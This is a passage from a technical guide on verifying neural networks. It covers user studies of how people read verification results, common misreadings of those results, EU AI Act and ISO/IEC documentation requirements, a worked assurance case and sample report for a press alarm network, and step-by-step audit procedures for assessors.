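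Disagreements between organisations are also hard to count. The 51.9% in the previous section covers only the 181 metrics that the site could compare directly. Among all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, the share is 7.2%. Some disagreements may come from errors in the software that matches different names for the same model or benchmark. In a check by hand, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. The site also shows one organisation reporting 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reporting 61.8% on the same benchmark, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models.

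Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, which they call safetywashing. They give no grades and set no pass mark, but acknowledge that they cannot fully prevent safetywashing. The site also doesn't indicate whether a score is high enough for a given use. Twelve people from government, industry and research gave feedback in interviews, and one called the time saved "huge". The interviewers recruited them through their own contacts, and a systematic study of how well readers understand the cards has yet to be done.

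### Do people understand verification results?

Little research examines how to show verification results to developers and assessors, and almost none of it concerns neural networks. The closest study in that field is in *NeuralVis*, where ten participants used the tool on two image classifiers. All of them completed their tasks in time, and they found the comparison of layers helpful, but they were examining adversarial images, not a verifier's verdicts. Work on ordinary software and robots provides better evidence.

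In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a formal specification allows. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, and paid them more for correct answers. Each participant saw 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, the notation for requirements over time from the section on closed-loop systems. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan met the specification or some plans that met it could lose.

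On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", which made them better at recognising valid specifications but worse at noticing invalid ones. They were also almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with better results (0.28).

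The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. This suggests that translating formulas into English may not solve the problem. The task resembles an assessor's review of a property, where overlooking a faulty specification is the more dangerous mistake. However, most participants were members of the public with little training, so assessors might do better.

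Training does not remove the problem, though. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines misconceptions about a related logic, including among people who had studied formal methods. It notes that a tool will check whatever property the user writes, even if the user has misunderstood it.

The Bosch engineers evaluated their explanations of traces in two studies. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann et al. (2023) first surveyed 41 colleagues. Of the 30 who gave an opinion, 24 found it hard to verify that detailed requirements were consistent with the general ones. But 29 of the 41 said formal verification would definitely or very probably make systems safer.

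In the second study, 13 engineers gave their opinions of a verification tool's raw output and of the explained version. Most found the explanation clearer and quicker to understand. Kaleeswaran and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely. But the study had no control group and a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own method. The comparison also relied on the engineers' own judgments of how well they understood, and the capture-the-flag study shows how unreliable such judgments can be.

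Simpler output does not always help either. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports online experiments with minimal counterexamples, which leave out everything not needed to show the error. These counterexamples helped participants in some cases and harmed their reasoning in others. Developers of neural network verifiers should therefore test their displays on users, for example by asking which inputs a proof covers and counting the correct answers.

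### Common misreadings

**"Unknown" means safe.** A summary that counts only violations encourages this mistake, because an unknown result then looks like a pass. Tumlin and colleagues report all the outcomes separately, as in these results for 50 queries on one benchmark:

| Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathWorks library | 20 | 11 | 19 | 0 |
| NNV, approximate | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
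| NNV, exact | 32 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

If all the verdicts are correct, 12 of the library's 19 unknown properties hold, four are false, and three are still open. Treating all 19 as safe would have hidden the four violations, and treating them all as failures would have been wrong for at least 12.

The percentage proved is a share of the input region, not a probability of safety. On the finest map above, the verifier proved the property for 95% of the square. That figure would be a probability only if every part of the square were equally likely to occur. If a tenth of the real inputs fell in the two corners that violate the property, the network would fail 10% of the time.

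For a network trained on census data, NNV proved for 89% of the test inputs that changing only a sensitive attribute would not change the prediction. The other 11% can include both unfair decisions and cases the tool could not settle, so the result does not mean that 11% of people would be treated unfairly. It also does not predict how many people would be treated unfairly in a different population. The caption for a percentage like this should state how many inputs were tested, where they came from, and how many of the rest were violations and how many were unknown.

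A two-dimensional plot of a system with more than two variables is a projection, which leaves out the other variables and can mislead. Suppose a drone must avoid a building 20 metres high and flies over it at 30 metres. A plot of its position on the ground omits height, so the drone appears to hit the building, and a real collision would look the same. A projection can also hide a violation. For example, a map of the drone's position would not show that it had exceeded its speed limit.

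Maps of networks with more than two inputs are often slices, which plot two inputs and fix the others at chosen values. A map for an ACAS Xu network might vary the distance and angle to the other aircraft and fix both speeds and the remaining angle. Even if the whole map is green, the property may fail at another speed. The caption of a slice should give the fixed values, and the caption of a projection should name the dimensions it leaves out.

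## Writing a verification report that an assessor can audit

Plots and tables help people understand a result. To decide whether to believe it, an assessor also needs the files behind it and an honest account of what those files leave out. Laws and standards list the contents of such documents in some detail but contain little about file formats.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes documentation a legal duty for providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, if the system is high-risk. Examples are software that ranks job applicants and software that controls part of a medical device. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces the list of required contents, and many of them have a counterpart in a verification report:

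| Point in Annex IV | Required content | Counterpart in a verification report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Versions of the system and its software, and the intended hardware | Model hash, runtime and processor |
| 2(b) | Design choices and the assumptions behind them | Assumptions of the proof |
| 2(g) | Testing procedures, data and metrics, with test logs and reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed | Query, tool, settings, verdict, log and signature |
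| 3 | Limits of performance, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and input specifications where appropriate | Input set, coverage and unknowns |
| 4 | Reasons why the performance metrics are appropriate | Reasons why the property captures the requirement |
| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's life | Changes that call for a new run |
| 7 | Standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Standards applied |

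The right-hand column is an interpretation, because Annex IV never mentions formal proof. The annex also doesn't specify a file format, so a provider can submit verifier results as a PDF, and the assessor may have to retype a query before running it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. One reason was that the supporting standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the standards are late again.

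Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A new hash shows that the model file has changed, but not whether the change is legally significant. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to provide.

In most of the listed areas, including recruitment and credit, providers assess themselves. Otherwise the assessor may be a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the job. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the documentation, can obtain the training and test data where it needs them, and can demand more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. Any certificate it issues under this procedure must contain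 the data needed to identify the system, and a hash of the model file is an obvious choice.

### What the standards add

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, jointly publish the most relevant standards. The standards are voluntary, but a provider can list them under point 7 of Annex IV.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview of methods. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods and is the most relevant to verifier reports. It requires a stability criterion to define at least the input values, the output values and the expected property, which are the X, the Y and the property of a verification problem. The criterion must hold over a whole domain, not just for a set of examples.

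Part 2 also allows two results to be compared only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective. A proof for pixel changes of up to 2/255 therefore cannot be ranked against one for 8/255. The standard recognises three outcomes (a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result), which match unsat, sat and unknown. None of its clauses covers the format of a report.

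Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), on statistical methods, is still a draft. The version circulated for comment requires developers to set thresholds and justify them in the documentation. It also recommends assessing any change of arithmetic at deployment, including a change in the order of calculations. A developer who verifies a network in exact arithmetic and ships it in 32-bit or 8-bit form would need separate evidence for that change.

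The 42119 series covers AI system testing in general. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), applies an existing family of software testing standards to AI and takes its documentation templates from them. The templates organise documents for human readers and do not define a data format. Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and has progressed slowly. Its first final draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and a second followed in February 2026.

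Aviation has its own rules. The AI Act's requirements do not bind aircraft makers directly, but the 2026 regulation obliges the EU to take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025, in notice NPA 2025-07. SAE International and EUROCAE, two aerospace standards bodies, have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

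*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, the 2025 paper that criticised ONNX's operator definitions, describes the concept paper and the joint draft as sets of high-level objectives that require the developer to show that the model performs its intended function and keeps its trained performance in the target environment. The paper adds that this requires an unambiguous description of the model, separate from the model itself. An ONNX file could be part of that description only once ONNX's operators have exact definitions.

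| Text | Status in late 2026 | Prescribes content? | Prescribes a machine-readable format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 | Yes, for robustness criteria | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | ISO/IEC lists a final draft awaiting approval | Yes, including reasons for thresholds | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published in November 2025 | Yes, through document templates | No |
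| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | ISO/IEC lists it as "under publication" | Guidance on processes | None in its stated scope |
| EASA guidance | Concept paper of 2024, detailed proposal of 2025 | Yes, as objectives | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Still a draft in 2025 | Yes, as objectives | No |

Both aviation texts were changing in 2025, so an applicant should agree with the authority on the applicable edition before writing the report. Developers in every sector can choose ONNX and VNN-LIB as their formats, since nothing in these texts prevents it.

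### Placing a proof in an assurance case

A verifier's result usually supports only one step in a longer argument about safety. An assurance case sets out the whole argument. It contains a claim about the system, evidence such as proofs and test results, and the reasons the evidence supports the claim.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, is a common way to draw such a case:

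| Element | Shape | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way a goal breaks down into smaller goals |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The scope or the definitions |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the argument takes as true |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice, such as a strategy |

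Arrows with filled heads lead from each goal to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond below a goal means the goal has no support yet.

The distance network from the first section can serve as an example if we give it a job. Suppose an industrial press has two sensors that measure the position of its ram, scaled so that 0 is fully raised and 1 is fully lowered. The network computes how far the two readings disagree and sends the result to an alarm unit. The unit treats any signal above 1 as a transmission error and ignores it, so the signal must never exceed 1. Written as indented text instead of shapes, the case could be:

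```
Goal 1: The signal to the alarm unit never exceeds 1
  Context: press model P7, software release 3.2
  Strategy: follow the signal from the sensors to the alarm unit

  Goal 2: Both network inputs lie between 0 and 1
    Solution: review and tests of the scaling code
  Goal 3: For such inputs, the exact output is at most 1
    Solution: unsat verdict with a checked certificate
  Goal 4: Rounding cannot push the output above 1
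    Solution: written argument about 32-bit arithmetic
  Goal 5: The press runs the verified file
    Solution: hash comparison at installation
```

The verifier's proof supports only goal 3, and it does not apply if goal 2 fails. For example, a badly calibrated sensor might report 1.02 while the other reports 0. The network would then return 1.02, and the alarm unit would ignore the signal when the sensors disagreed most.

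Goal 4 is easy to support for this network. The difference between two numbers from 0 to 1 lies between −1 and 1. The 32-bit format can store −1 and 1 exactly, so rounding to the nearest stored number cannot move the difference outside that range. ReLU adds no rounding error, and neither does the final sum, because at least one of its terms is zero. A network with thousands of weights would need a calculated allowance for rounding, such as Murray's.

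The case also depends on ONNX Runtime computing subtraction and ReLU as the verifier assumes. Most assessors would probably accept this assumption for two such simple operations, but they should ask for tests for Softmax, because its default behaviour changed between operator sets.

A safety case can look complete and still be poor. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 severely criticised the safety case, partly because about 40% of the hazards had been left "open" and about 30% "unclassified". A diagram should therefore show unsupported goals as plainly as supported ones, and a verification report should show unknown verdicts just as plainly.

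### A one-page report

The following report covers goals 3 and 4. The tools, names and hashes are invented, and the hashes appear here in shortened form.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Report | P7-R1, version 1, 3 December 2026, signed by A. Example, verification engineer |
| Requirement | The signal to the alarm unit never exceeds 1, because the unit ignores larger values |
| Property | For all x1 and x2 from 0 to 1, y ≤ 1 |
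| Query | `p7-r1.vnnlib`, VNN-LIB 2.0, SHA-256 `b41c…07e9`; asks for an allowed input with y > 1 |
| Model | `distance.onnx`, SHA-256 `3fa2…c81d`, operator set 13, no separate weights file |
| Arithmetic | `real` in the query; `float32` in the press, with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on the processor of controller C4 |
| Tool | ExampleVerifier 1.4.2; certificate checker ExampleCheck 0.9 |
| Settings | Splitting on ReLUs, 60-second limit, one processor core; full command in `run.log` |
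| Verdict | unsat after 0.2 seconds |
| Evidence | `p7-r1.cert`, SHA-256 `90de…4b12`, two cases, accepted by ExampleCheck; rounding argument in `rounding.pdf` |
| Coverage | Every pair of readings from 0 to 1 in exact arithmetic; no readings outside that range |
| Assumptions | The scaling code keeps readings between 0 and 1; the runtime computes the operators as the verifier assumes; the press runs the file named above |
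| Queries by verdict | 2 queries: 1 unsat, 0 sat, 1 unknown |
| Unknown | The same query with type `float32`, with no answer after 60 seconds; the rounding argument covers this case |
| New run needed after | Any change to the model, the query, the scaling code, the runtime or the processor |

The report gives the unknown verdict its own row, even though a written argument addresses the query the tool could not decide. An assessor may disagree with that argument and needs to know that no tool has confirmed it. Leaving out the `float32` query would make the report look better, with one query and one proof, but would give the assessor less information.

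With many queries, the counts matter more. Suppose a developer runs 200 queries and gets 171 unsat, 6 sat, 15 unknown and 8 timeouts. "No violation found in 97% of cases" would be accurate but misleading, because the developer has proved only 85.5% of the properties, disproved 3% and left 11.5% unsettled. The report should list the 23 unsettled queries in an appendix, because they may all concern one part of the input set.

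The coverage row should use the application's units where possible. A reader who knows presses can judge "all positions from fully raised to fully lowered" more easily than "the unit square".

The report can fit on one page only because the files contain the details. The developer should store the model, queries, certificates, logs and a list of their hashes in one folder, and sign the list along with the report. For a language model, the page would refer to an evaluation record instead of a certificate, and the verdict row would contain a score with its uncertainty.

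### The audit, step by step

The assessor should check the hash first, because the later checks are useless if the file is wrong. The file should come from a finished press, not from the developer's archive. A different hash usually means that somebody has retrained or replaced the network, though exporting the same weights with newer software can also change it. In either case, the developer has to rerun the verifier or show that the two files compute the same function. The assessor should also check the hashes of the query and the certificate, since somebody may have corrected the query after the run. The hash doesn't cover the scaling code or the runtime, so the assessor has to inspect those separately.

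Next, the assessor compares the property with the requirement, preferably before looking at the verdict. The capture-the-flag study showed that reading alone is unreliable, so it is better to invent a few situations, decide from the system's purpose what should happen in each, and then check whether the property matches those decisions.

For the press, one useful situation is a reading of 0.9 from one sensor and 0.1 from the other, with an output of 0. The alarm would stay silent during a serious disagreement, yet the property allows it. A network that always returned 0 would get the same unsat verdict. The report is correct, but its requirement is too weak to show that the alarm works. The assessor can ask for a second requirement, that the signal is never lower than the true disagreement. It takes two queries with the same input limits, one for each direction. The first contains this condition:

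```
(assert (< Y[0] (- X[0] X[1])))
```

The second swaps `X[0]` and `X[1]`. Both are unsat in exact arithmetic because the output equals the larger of the two differences. The constant network would fail at least one of them.

The assessor should also look for logged readings outside the input set. A single reading of 1.02 would show that the assumption about the scaling code is false.

The third step is to replay counterexamples. The press report has none, but an earlier version with a limit of 0.8 would have listed (1, 0), which gives an output of 1. The assessor should run each counterexample in the deployed runtime and then, if possible, through the whole product, starting with the sensor readings. If an input violates the property in the verifier but not in the product, the cause may be rounding, different preprocessing or a bug in the verifier. The assessor should also read the developer's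 reasons for dismissing any counterexample as impossible.

Counterexamples from older versions are worth replaying on the new model. If one still causes a violation, the fix has failed. Even if all of them pass, the fix may have moved the violation to a nearby input, so the developer also needs a new proof.

Fourth, the assessor checks the certificates with a checker from an independent source, using the original model and query files rather than a simplified network or a translated query. The assessor would be wise to test the checker too, since Philipp's early version had a bug. For the press, the assessor can change `>` to `>=` in the query and resubmit the old certificate. The new query is satisfiable at (1, 0), so a checker that still accepts the certificate is faulty.

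A valid certificate settles the query in exact arithmetic, but it cannot repair a weak property.

Last comes a rerun of some queries with a second verifier, chosen so that it shares as little code as possible with the first. This matters most for unsat verdicts without certificates. The assessor should draw the sample at random after the developer has submitted the report, so that the developer cannot prepare for it. If a share p of the verdicts is wrong, a random sample of n contains at least one wrong verdict with probability

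1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of wrong verdicts | Sample size for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures assume a large number of queries and a second tool that detects every wrong verdict in the sample. The second assumption is optimistic. If the tool returns "unknown" for a query, the assessor should count that query as unchecked. Errors tend to cluster. The faulty bounds for average pooling affected only networks with that operation, so a sample should include every type of network in the report.

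When the tools disagree, the assessor should examine the sat verdict, because it comes with an input that anyone can run. If the input clearly violates the property, the unsat verdict is wrong, and the assessor should stop relying on other uncertified proofs from the tool that returned it until the developer has found the cause.

### When the developer will not share the weights

Many developers treat their model weights as trade secrets. According to the European Commission, Annex VII of the EU AI Act lets a notified body see a model's parameters only if it needs them, has exhausted all other reasonable ways to check conformity, and gives its reasons. An assessor should therefore expect to begin without access to them.

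Some of the audit is still possible if the assessor can send inputs to the model and see its outputs:

| Step | What the assessor can do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Match the hash | Compare the hashes in successive reports, or watch the developer compute one | Whether a remote service runs that file |
| Reread the property | Everything, since this step needs only the requirement and the query | Nothing new |
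| Replay counterexamples | Send the inputs and compare the outputs | Small violations, if the service rounds its outputs or returns only labels |
| Check certificates | Very little, because the checker derives its conditions from the weights | Whether the proof is valid |
| Rerun a sample | Choose the tool and the queries, and ask the developer to run them | Whether the developer used the right file |

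The assessor can also run new tests. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all pass, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs from the same source violate the property. This is much weaker evidence than a proof, for the reasons given in the section on closed-loop systems. The developer may limit the number of tests, because an outsider with enough exact outputs can reconstruct a small ReLU network.

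Publishing the certificate without the weights would not help much, because the checker could not confirm it. The multipliers may also reveal part of the network. In a certificate of the kind shown earlier, every variable cancels exactly, so each case gives the reader equations that the weights must satisfy.

A supervised check is the simplest remedy. The assessor brings a clean computer with a checker and a second verifier to the developer's premises. The developer loads the model, and the assessor computes its hash, checks the certificates and reruns a sample. The assessor leaves with the verdicts and the hash, while the computer and the weights stay behind. This lets the assessor carry out all five steps on the file that the developer loaded. A third party that both sides trust could do the same.

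Two technical methods could replace the visit. Some processors can sign a statement that a particular program ran on a file with a particular hash, so the assessor would have to trust the chip's maker instead of the developer. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result. It could in principle show that a certificate is valid for a network whose weights only the developer knows. This method suits certificate checking better than verification, because checking consists mostly of multiplication and addition, but the computing resources needed grow quickly with the size of the network and the proof.

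Neither a visit nor a cryptographic proof about a file shows which model a remote service uses the next day. To check this, the assessor can record the model's outputs for a few hundred secret inputs during the visit and later send the same inputs to the service. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the developer has changed the model or its preprocessing since the audit. Identical outputs suggest that nothing has changed, but a slightly retrained network could also produce them.
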